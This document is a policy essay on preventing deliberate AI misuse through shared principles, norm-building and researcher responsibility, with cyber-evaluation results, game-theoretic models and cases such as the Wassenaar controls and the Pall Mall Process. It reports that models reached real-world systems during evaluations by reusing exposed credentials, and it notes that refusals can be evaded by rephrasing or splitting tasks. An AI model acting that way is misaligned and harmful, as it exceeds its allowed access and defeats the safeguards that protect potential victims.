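# Common principles for AI safety and a culture of responsibility among states and researchers

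## AI misuse and who is in a position to prevent it

AI misuse, or malicious use, is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. Criminals use AI systems to defraud people and break into computer networks, governments can use them to repress their own citizens, and many experts worry that someone will use them to help build a biological weapon. Proposals for preventing misuse often call for common principles, which are general statements of aims and values that states and AI companies would share. They also often call for a culture of responsibility among researchers, meaning training, habits and expectations that lead scientists and engineers to think about harmful uses of their work and prevent them. Neither comes with a means of enforcement, and it is unclear how much misuse they could stop.

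### The systems and the ways they cause harm

Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a business letter, whereas older systems usually did one job. The term "frontier model" has no technical cut-off. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no minimum size or amount of computing power. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, so only a few organisations can do it.

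How a company releases a model matters as much as how capable the model is. If the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on its own servers, customers send in requests and get back answers, and the company can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns or close an account. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. This benefits researchers and organisations with little money, but the company cannot take the model back, and users can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible and adds that open models have come much closer to closed ones in capability. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory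 knowledge relevant to biological risk.

Much of what these models can do is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to break in. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives this example, along with a drone that could carry a parcel or a bomb, and describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". If this is right, researchers cannot avoid contributing to misuse just by declining to work on harmful things, because the same work can often be used for good or harm.

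Intent separates malicious use from the other ways AI does damage. If a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice, it has malfunctioned, and the result is an accident. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Some recent events are closer to loss of control than to malicious use. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. To the victim, this may look the same as a deliberate break-in, but the people running the tests did not intend to attack anyone. Rules of conduct can apply to people who mean harm and to those who supply them, but a model that misbehaves by itself is first an engineering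 problem. People also disagree about what counts as malicious, especially when the user is a government, since the same surveillance tool can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens.

### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in a network intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the case as one of a growing number in which developers have found attackers, some of them linked to states, using their models for hacking. The use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is also well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is.

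A year later the tools had spread. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but, as Martin noted at the time, nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, against organisations in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out an attack over many steps. Its makers had designed it for red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. The most prominent of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

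The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that hostile actors will gain speed, scale and efficiency, but that their goals will not fundamentally change. Attacks are also hard to count because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a rise in recorded attacks can come from better detection. The evidence so far is mostly of old crimes done faster and more cheaply. This still increases the risk for anyone who relied on attackers not having time to look for every weakness.

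Governments now measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which makes progress in this capability clearer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small and weakly defended one. AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2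 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the figures show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, the pace of progress is striking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, still judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks.

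Concern about biological misuse rests more on what AI models can do than on known attacks. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice, since an attacker would still have to obtain the equipment and materials and do the laboratory work.

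### What each party controls

The World Internet Conference report argues that whoever actually controls a model, has the information and can respond should carry the matching duties. Applied to misuse, this principle gives researchers, developers and states quite different duties.

Researchers make the earliest decisions, choosing which questions to study, what to publish and in how much detail. They may also be the first to foresee a harmful application, in time to warn the people it would hurt. However, Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other groups reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, so withholding a result may delay misuse only briefly. Researchers at companies can also object to a product, but they may not have the final say over who uses it.

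Developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models, are in a position to prevent misuse because they decide whether to release the weights, who gets access, and which requests a model should refuse. These safeguards are improving. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company's Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But roughly one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request or split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

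The larger problem for a careful developer is that its safeguards cover only its own models. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the recent attacks partly to cheap, capable open models and partly to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. If a company finds a criminal group among its customers and closes the accounts, the group can download an open-weight model the same day and carry on. The company cannot search premises, arrest anyone or make a competitor take the same care.

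States can prevent some misuse because they control criminal law, intelligence services and diplomacy, and can impose duties on every company in their territory. But they often lack information about it. Evidence of an attack may be in a company's logs, and a government that wants to test a closed model with its safeguards off, as AISI did, needs the developer's cooperation. Many governments have not built channels for sharing such information. When the World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

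A state's laws also apply only within its borders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if a government closes off open-weight models and does nothing else, it pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Some governments sponsor the attackers, a problem no domestic law will fix. That leaves diplomacy, which requires some agreement on what states may not do.

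This division leaves out a fourth group, the people who run the networks under attack. If good basic security would stop nearly everything the NCSC has seen, one could argue with some justification that these defenders are in the best position to prevent misuse and that talk of principles is a distraction. AI helps them too. For example, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But patches have to be installed, and small firms and poor states are often slow to install them. Patching also does not help victims of faked intimate images or cloned voices.

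Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe preventing AI misuse as a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if everyone took precautions, but those who take them bear the burden alone if others do not. They consulted more than 200 experts for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the UN's disarmament office. Smaller companies commonly told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They concluded that self-governance by the AI community will not be enough, and that governments have to set minimum standards together.

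### Where the phrase "culture of responsibility" comes from

In AI, the phrase goes back to the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford. The workshop brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report's 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group and companies. They included Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic.

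One argument is that AI weakens the trade-off attackers have always faced between scale and quality. A generic fraudulent email goes to millions of people but fools very few, while a message written for one victim works much better but takes skilled labour. AI does that labour cheaply, so more people can attack more targets, more effectively. It also puts distance between attackers and victims, which makes attackers harder to identify and perhaps more willing to act. Once these tools exist, it is difficult to keep them from people who would misuse them, because software and ideas spread so easily.

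The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let it influence what they study, that the field adopt good practices from areas with longer experience, such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. It also listed "Promoting a Culture of Responsibility" as the third of four priority areas for further research, on the grounds that AI researchers and their employers are in a unique position to shape the security of a world that uses AI. An encouraging precedent was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists who had worked on recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different organisms, promoted a moratorium on certain experiments.

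The authors did not claim to know that this would work. Their discussion of culture consisted mostly of questions about education, ethical standards, protection for whistleblowers and the stories people tell about AI. They worried that companies might use security as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests. They expected attempts to limit the spread of AI code to fall short, since compliance would be imperfect and well-funded actors could steal what they wanted. They added that better policing with AI would do nothing against abuses by authoritarian states. They also acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves on many points.

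*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looked about five years ahead, to 2023. Its prediction that AI would expand existing threats has held up best, though it came true somewhat late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges it very likely that AI contributed to recent growth in phishing and deepfakes, and finds that in cyberattacks AI has mainly sped up or enlarged methods that already existed. The 2018 report's more dramatic scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister, were only illustrations. The report also tentatively suggested that companies might let customers use a powerful system through a central service without handing over the system itself, which is how developers now sell closed frontier models. It questioned how long this arrangement could last once more people had the computing power and skill to build their own systems.

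## What a norm is and how it could restrain misuse

The technology doesn't force developers to refuse dangerous requests or keep their models' weights private. Where no law applies, the remaining restraint is people's shared expectations of one another, which social scientists call norms. Most of their research on norms concerns human rights, the laws of war and, more recently, cybersecurity, which is probably the nearest precedent for AI misuse.

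### The four parts of a norm

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein gave the standard definition of norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) divides this definition into identity, behaviour, propriety and collective expectation. Suppose people came to expect companies that train frontier models to check, before release, whether the models could help someone build a biological weapon. The identity is "company that trains frontier models", and the norm influences only companies that see themselves that way. The behaviour is testing before release. Propriety is the basis for thinking that testing is right, which could be law, politics, religion, culture or professional standards. The expectation is collective if each company knows that the others expect it to test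 and will think worse of it if it does not. Finnemore and Hollis compare such shared expectations to paper money, which has value only because everyone believes it does.

Nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. Finnemore gives an example in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The US government spoke out against commercial cyber espionage, in which states hack foreign companies for business secrets, but a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Likewise, an AI company that publishes rules for its whole industry has only proposed a norm.

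A norm can define the behaviour it requires exactly or loosely. An exact norm, such as "Refuse every request for instructions to make a nerve agent", settles in advance what a developer should do. With a loose one, such as "Take reasonable care that criminals do not use your model", people have to judge afterwards whether the developer did enough. The US Federal Trade Commission takes the loose approach when it tells companies to protect customers' data with "reasonable" security. Compliance with an exact norm is easier to check, but AI changes so fast that the norm may soon be out of date.

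People can also share an expectation for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of the norm that anyone who discovers a flaw in software should disclose it responsibly. Software companies support it to protect their profits, some researchers for the bounty and others out of duty to society, governments for national security, and users for privacy. This is encouraging for AI, since American and Chinese developers could agree not to help anyone make a pathogen even if they agree on little else.

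States sometimes agree to norms insincerely. In 1975 the Soviet Union accepted human rights obligations in the Helsinki Accords that it did not mean to honour. Campaigners founded Helsinki Watch, now Human Rights Watch, and used the text to press for change. Finnemore and Hollis cite the case as evidence that lip service can turn into compliance over time. But insincere agreement may not lead to compliance. Finnemore's Carnegie paper also mentions Saudi Arabia, which signed the UN convention on discrimination against women with reservations, and where efforts to hold the government to it have had little success.

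### Principles, laws, technical standards and habits

"AI should benefit humanity" is a principle that almost anyone can sign, because it doesn't require anyone in particular to act. Finnemore argues that this vagueness is part of the political appeal of principles, and that norms are more controversial and more useful because they make identifiable people accountable. A principle is a norm if it makes clear who should do what and the people concerned share that understanding. Most declarations on AI by governments and companies have yet to meet these conditions.

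A law applies to people whether or not they agree with it. If a parliament makes it a crime to publish a faked intimate image of someone without their consent, a court can punish a person who sees nothing wrong with doing so. Laws and norms often support each other, and campaigners frequently try to get their norm written into law. But people widely ignored copyright law when they shared files online, because they did not accept the expectation behind it.

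Engineers agree on technical standards, such as a common file format for marking images as AI-generated, so that their products work together. A company that used its own format would cause inconvenience, but people would blame it only once they thought that companies ought to label such images. The boundary between technical standards and norms is blurred, and Finnemore and Hollis count some technical conventions as norms.

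A mere regularity is something people usually do without anyone thinking they must. AI companies tend to number their models, but nobody would object if a company named its models after rivers. Habits can turn into norms. People who sit down at random on the first day of a week of meetings tend to return to the same chairs, and by Friday everyone recognizes each chair as someone's. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014 partly to keep commercial espionage from becoming normal through unchallenged repetition. Similarly, if developers keep publishing the weights of ever more dangerous models and nobody objects, people may come to regard this as acceptable without ever having decided so.

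### How norms spread

Finnemore and Hollis describe three tools for spreading a norm, which its supporters often combine: incentives, persuasion and socialisation.

Incentives are rewards and punishments. Powerful states can offer trade deals or threaten sanctions, and the European Union backs its data protection rules with very large fines. Weaker groups can organise boycotts or publish lists of the best and worst companies. People who comply only for the reward will probably stop when the reward ends, unless compliance has become a habit by then.

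Persuasion means changing minds by giving reasons, and much depends on how campaigners describe the problem. Most people saw anti-personnel land mines as dull defensive equipment, but the campaign against them in the 1990s presented them as weapons that maim children years after a war ends. Such descriptions are hard to dislodge once people accept them, so it helps to be early. In AI, one side describes publishing model weights as scientific openness, and the other describes it as handing out a dangerous tool that nobody can take back.

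Socialisation relies on the wish to belong. A new AI company might publish a safety policy because the companies it admires have one, whatever it thinks of the contents. Critics can exploit the same wish by naming and shaming a company, or by pointing out that it is not doing what it said it would. Professional training also socialises people. Doctors learn to value life above all else, and over a career this becomes part of how they see themselves. A culture of responsibility among AI researchers would have to work in much the same way.

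*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages that a successful norm goes through. It emerges when a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to adopt it. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as the remaining states adopt it to gain legitimacy or esteem or to fit in. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

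It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and then about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Some 60 states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December. In both cases the tipping point came when about a third of all states had joined. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third threshold only as a tentative hypothesis. They had no theory of why tipping happens, and both examples are successes. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement did not, though it had many of the same organisers as the suffrage movement. Finnemore and Hollis think failure may be the most common outcome.

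Which states join also matters. A critical state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, however many others join. French and British support for the land mine ban was important because both countries made land mines. For AI misuse, the critical parties are the few countries and companies that can build frontier models.

The content of a norm may also affect how likely it is to be accepted. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread easily across cultures, especially when the chain of cause and effect is short. This is a disadvantage for norms about releasing models, because there may be several other people and a year or two between a developer publishing a model's weights and a hospital's computers failing.

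### Two developers and a choice

A simple example from game theory helps clarify when expectations alone could be enough. Suppose two developers each have an AI model that would help criminals break into computer networks. Without knowing what the other will do, each must choose whether to restrain itself until the safeguards are better or release the model now. The invented numbers represent what one developer gets, combining profit, reputation and the damage that misuse does to the industry.

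| | Rival restrains | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer releases | 3 | 2 |

A developer that releases alone wins customers but suffers from the backlash, so its payoff is 3, less than it would get from mutual restraint. If it is the only one to hold back, it loses its customers and the misuse happens anyway.

Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and release is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is above 2/3.

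If each developer thinks there is a 50% chance the other will restrain, restraint has an expected payoff of 2 and release 2.5, so both release. If a norm raises that probability, p, to 0.8, restraint has an expected payoff of 3.2 and release 2.8, so both restrain. The norm changes their decisions without fines or any change to the payoffs in the table. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

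However, a developer has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends, because even if it plans to release, it gets 3 instead of 2 when its rival holds back. Its rival therefore has a reason to doubt the promise. A developer would be more convincing if it did something that would do more harm to a company planning to break its word than to one planning to keep it, such as letting outsiders inspect its release plans.

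If the reward for releasing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the market is worth more or the backlash is weaker, releasing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be the better choice only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by releasing, however much it trusts the other to hold back, so both release and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back.

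A penalty for releasing can make restraint the better choice. Let d be the chance that someone detects the release and F the penalty that follows. A developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 4 by restraining and 5 − dF by releasing, so it restrains if dF is greater than 1. If only one breach in four is detected, F must be greater than 4, which is the entire payoff from mutual restraint. A developer that is less sure of its rival needs a stronger deterrent: dF must exceed 2 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. An expected penalty slightly above 1 can therefore preserve restraint among developers who already trust each other, but starting restraint among developers who expect their rivals to release can take an expected penalty slightly above 2.

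The model leaves out a good deal. There are more than two developers, and a single release may undo everyone else's restraint. In a stag hunt with six developers, each has to believe that all five others will hold back. If they decide independently, the chance of that is above 2/3 only if each is at least about 92 percent likely to hold back. Developers also interact repeatedly, which helps because they can respond to a breach in the next round, but their response can't bring back published weights. The table also omits the victims of misuse and the criminals. The criminals will not restrain themselves, so a norm among developers can only limit what they have to work with.

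The payoffs in the game are also fixed, but in practice norms can change them. If a company's researchers would be ashamed to release a dangerous model, or would resign over it, the company loses something by releasing it even if no outsider ever finds out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a loss of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Conscience does not depend on detection, which is the best theoretical reason for wanting a culture of responsibility as well as agreements between companies and states.

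### The argument in five premises

The case for preventing misuse through shared principles and professional responsibility rests on five premises:

1. People who misuse AI depend on things that developers, researchers and states control.
2. These parties can agree on what misuse is.
3. Stated expectations change conduct.
4. Others can see breaches and respond to them.
5. Enough of the parties that matter take part.

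If all five are true, shared principles should reduce misuse, though not end it. The argument may well work for some kinds of misuse and fail for others. For example, control over supplies helps much more against biological weapons than against voice-cloning fraud, and agreement on what counts as misuse is easier to imagine for pathogens than for surveillance.

How much each premise matters depends on the incentives. In the stag hunt, a norm works mainly through stated expectations, which raise each developer's confidence in the others, and punishing breaches is less important. In the prisoner's dilemma, stated expectations achieve nothing by themselves, and the norm depends entirely on detecting and responding to breaches, or on conscience. It would therefore be very useful to know which of the two games better describes developers' situation. That probably changes with the market, and a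 company has an obvious motive to say that competition leaves it no choice.

The number of parties a norm needs is also uncertain. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, adoption by a third of the world's states may be enough to start a cascade. Even then, a single well-funded developer may undo everyone else's restraint by publishing its model weights.

### Do norms only record what the powerful already want?

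Many scholars of international relations doubt that stated expectations change what states do. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) is the classic statement of this view, known as realism. Mearsheimer argues that each state tries to be stronger than its rivals because no government stands above them, they can all hurt each other, and none can be certain what the others intend. States make rules together, but these reflect the interests of the most powerful and have "minimal influence" on what states do. In his account, the balance of power kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was essentially an American tool for managing that balance. A realist would expect a norm against AI misuse to last as long as the strongest states had no use for the forbidden conduct.

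Mearsheimer adds that states care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with others. Suppose each party in the stag hunt above values only its lead over the other. Mutual restraint and mutual release are then both worth 0, while a party that releases alone gains a lead of 3 and leaves the other 3 behind. Release is now the better choice whatever the other party does, and trust no longer helps, even though the original payoffs favoured cooperation. If governments see AI mainly as a race with a rival, these payoffs may be closer to their thinking than the original table.

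States can keep most of their promises without being restrained by them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with international agreements, but argued that this is often because they write treaties that require little of them. The same caution applies to AI companies. A developer that earns its money by selling access to a closed model gives up nothing when it promises not to publish the weights. To show that a norm has an effect, one needs a case in which somebody made a sacrifice they would not otherwise have made.

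Treaties outside trade and finance have often failed to achieve their intended effects, according to research by Hoffman and colleagues cited in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary on vaccine supply. Those that succeeded did so through socialisation and other normative processes rather than long-term legal mechanisms alone, which counts in favour of norms. But the researchers also found that adding enforcement mechanisms was the main change that could make treaties more effective.

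The best-known reply to Mearsheimer comes from constructivism, the view that shared ideas help to create the interests states pursue. *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995) accepts all of Mearsheimer's assumptions about states but denies that rivalry follows from them. Five hundred British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones because the United States and Britain understand each other to be friends. In Wendt's view, states learn distrust from how they treat each other, and they can sometimes unlearn it, as when the Soviet Union set out to reassure the West in the late 1980s. If this is right, norms help form the interests of powerful states, so it is a mistake to ask whether norms can overcome those interests.

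I think this is a good answer to the claim that norms can never matter, but it gives less support to any particular declaration.

Wendt says that constructivism does not predict peace, and that shared ideas can sustain an arms race as easily as a friendship. He also holds that such ideas exist only in what states do, so a promise that changes nobody's behaviour would not count for much. Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, finds Wendt's position trivially true if it means that states' identities can change, but wrong if it means that states share a system of moral beliefs.

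Other critics asked why states bother with institutions if they achieve so little. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, doubted that policymakers were collectively deluded, given how much realist ideas already influenced them. Ruggie pointed out that American leaders after the Second World War pursued the United Nations and European unification as well as a favourable balance of power, over the objections of realists at the time.

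The land mine ban is a better test because the United States, the most powerful state, opposed it and refused to join. Canada and a coalition of campaigners led the effort, and the norm spread anyway. The United States kept using mines in South Korea, but its officials felt the need to explain why it had to, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that they recognised the norm. The case suggests that a norm can spread without the consent of powerful states and still fail to restrain them where they think their security is at stake.

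Realism is also a theory about states, which have no government above them. AI companies answer to governments, courts, customers and employees who can leave, and researchers may care a great deal about their colleagues' good opinion. Mearsheimer's objection is therefore much stronger against a promise by governments not to use AI for espionage than against an expectation that engineers will test a model before releasing it.

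## What counts as malicious use, and who decides

Shared principles against misuse can work only if the parties mean roughly the same thing by misuse, which is the second of the five premises. Nearly everyone would agree that a criminal who uses an AI model to empty pensioners' bank accounts is misusing it. People disagree much more about a spy who uses the same model to read a foreign minister's email, or a police force that uses it to find the organisers of a protest.

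### Intent, effect and tool

Under a definition based on intent, a use is malicious if the user means to harm someone. This is the ordinary sense of the word, but a developer can't observe intent, only the words of a request, and a thief and a security consultant can type the same words.

Under a definition by effect, a use is malicious if it does harm, regardless of the user's intent. The glossary of *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), comes close to this by counting any state or non-state body that conducts harmful cyber activity as a malicious actor. Under such a definition, a government can't excuse harmful use by claiming good intentions. However, harm usually becomes clear only after it is too late to refuse the user's request, and applying the definition requires agreement on what counts as harm.

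The third possibility is to forbid certain tools, whoever holds them. This works well for nerve agents, which have almost no peaceful uses and which a customs officer can check for without having to determine anyone's intent, but it works badly for software. When UN members debated a treaty on information security, most opposed it, partly because they could not classify and restrict dual-use technologies as weapons, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

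### Five hard cases

Espionage is hard to classify under all three definitions. A government that steals another's secrets means to gain at its expense, which sounds malicious, yet Hurel (2025), in *Global Compendium on Responsible Cyber Behaviour*, describes espionage as tacitly "acceptable" among states. The immediate effect may be small, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Classifying by tool doesn't separate spying from sabotage, because an intruder who can read a power company's files can often shut down its computers too. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* treats espionage as a grey area until it crosses certain thresholds, such as interference with critical infrastructure or elections. Groups linked to China have used language models to scout American government and military networks, and Western agencies also break into foreign networks.

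If a government watches its whole population through AI-equipped cameras, it will say that it is preventing crime, and its officials may believe this. Judging the surveillance by intent then depends on whether one trusts the government. One could instead judge it by its effects, such as the number of journalists imprisoned, but the government may regard those arrests as a benefit. It may be more useful to look at procedure, including whether a judge approved the surveillance, whether it ends on a fixed date, and whether the people under surveillance can complain to anyone. Outsiders can check these things more easily than motives, though a repressive government can always appoint judges who will approve what it wants.

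The laws of war consider both intent and foreseeable effects. Commanders may attack military targets but may not aim at civilians, and they must call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. An army that kills civilians because its targeting system used old data may have been reckless, and may have broken the law, without being malicious. A literal definition by intent would make almost every use of AI in military targeting malicious, because armies mean to harm people. Some states want to ban autonomous weapons outright, which would be a definition by tool, while others prefer voluntary guidelines. A UN expert group has agreed that such weapons must remain under human control and comply with the laws of war.

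Honest and dishonest political campaigns both try to change minds and votes, so deception is a better test of malicious use than intent or effect. In February 2025, a disinformation network called Storm-1679 fabricated a television news segment claiming that the American aid agency had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that millions of people saw it before fact-checkers could respond. But that test requires somebody to decide what is false, and a law against AI-made falsehoods that protects voters in one country could silence critics in another that lacks independent courts.

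As part of their job, security researchers often write exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a program, to prove that the flaw is real. They send the exploit to the program's maker, who can use it to test the repair. Their intentions are good and the effects usually are too, although criminals may copy an exploit that a researcher publishes too early. Defining malicious use by the tool involved, as governments tried to do in 2013, would count this work as malicious.

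### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control their export under their own laws. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong, but China and Israel do not. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and human rights researchers found that European companies had sold spyware, which secretly collects data from phones and computers, to governments that used it against dissidents. The best-known sellers were Gamma Group, which marketed FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team.

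In December 2013 the members added controls on intrusion software. They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They took care to leave the intrusion software itself off the list, so the controls didn't apply to people who carried an infected phone across a border. The controls covered the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, which in export law includes technical knowledge.

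Researchers protested that the definition covered their ordinary work. An exploit written to prove that a flaw exists does what the definition describes, and an explanation of how it works is knowledge that helps someone develop intrusion software. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore need an export licence to tell the company about it, and criminals might find the same flaw before the licence arrived.

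The dispute peaked in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and withdrew the draft. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties. The contest was meant to find flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

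The controls also did not obviously stop the companies they were aimed at. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries. It revoked the licence only in 2016, after an intruder had published internal files showing that the company's customers included Sudan and Ethiopia.

The United States reopened negotiations with the other members, and in December 2017 they amended the text to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also limited the software controls more closely to products for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded tools limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. The United States applied the amended controls in March 2022, with an exception that lets companies export to most customers without a licence.

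The amendments fixed the definition by adding purposes to it. A researcher who sends technical details abroad to report a flaw needs no licence, but someone who sends the same details to help a customer attack people may well need one. The members had started from the tool because officials can inspect it, but found that they also had to consider intent.

AI developers face the same problem. If a model refuses every request for attack code, its developer is in effect defining malicious use by the tool requested, which turns away the people who repair systems. The developer could instead ask customers to prove that they work in security, but then a private company would be running something like a licensing office, with the same delays and the same risk of shutting out independent researchers.

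### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France returned to the spyware trade in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London. It brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners to discuss what diplomats call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. These include spyware, knowledge of unrepaired software flaws, and hackers for hire. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought them, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

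*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) defines "irresponsible use" rather than listing forbidden tools. Such use threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, and it also either lacks safeguards and oversight or conflicts with international law or the UN's framework for state behaviour. The definition covers the effects of use and the procedures around it, but leaves out the user's motives.

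Under the code, governments should consider the risk of repression before they license an export, and license it only for a specific customer and a lawful purpose. They should record who authorised each use of these tools at home and let a court, legislature or other independent body review it. They should also discourage their own trained hackers from selling their skills to irresponsible buyers after leaving government. The code is voluntary, and much of its wording is weak. In 17 of its 47 practices, states undertake only to explore opportunities to act.

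The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 governments supporting the code when it launched in April 2025. Twenty-seven have now signed it, including the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Ghana. Poland, Hungary and Greece also signed, although Panagiotopoulos lists all three among the countries where significant spyware abuses have occurred. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, were still not taking part in July 2026.

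On 11 November 2026 governments in the process adopted a second text, this time for companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools. Under the guidelines, these companies should vet their customers, monitor how customers use the tools, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, as Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Companies face no penalties for ignoring them, but the governments that buy the tools and license their export are supposed to apply pressure.

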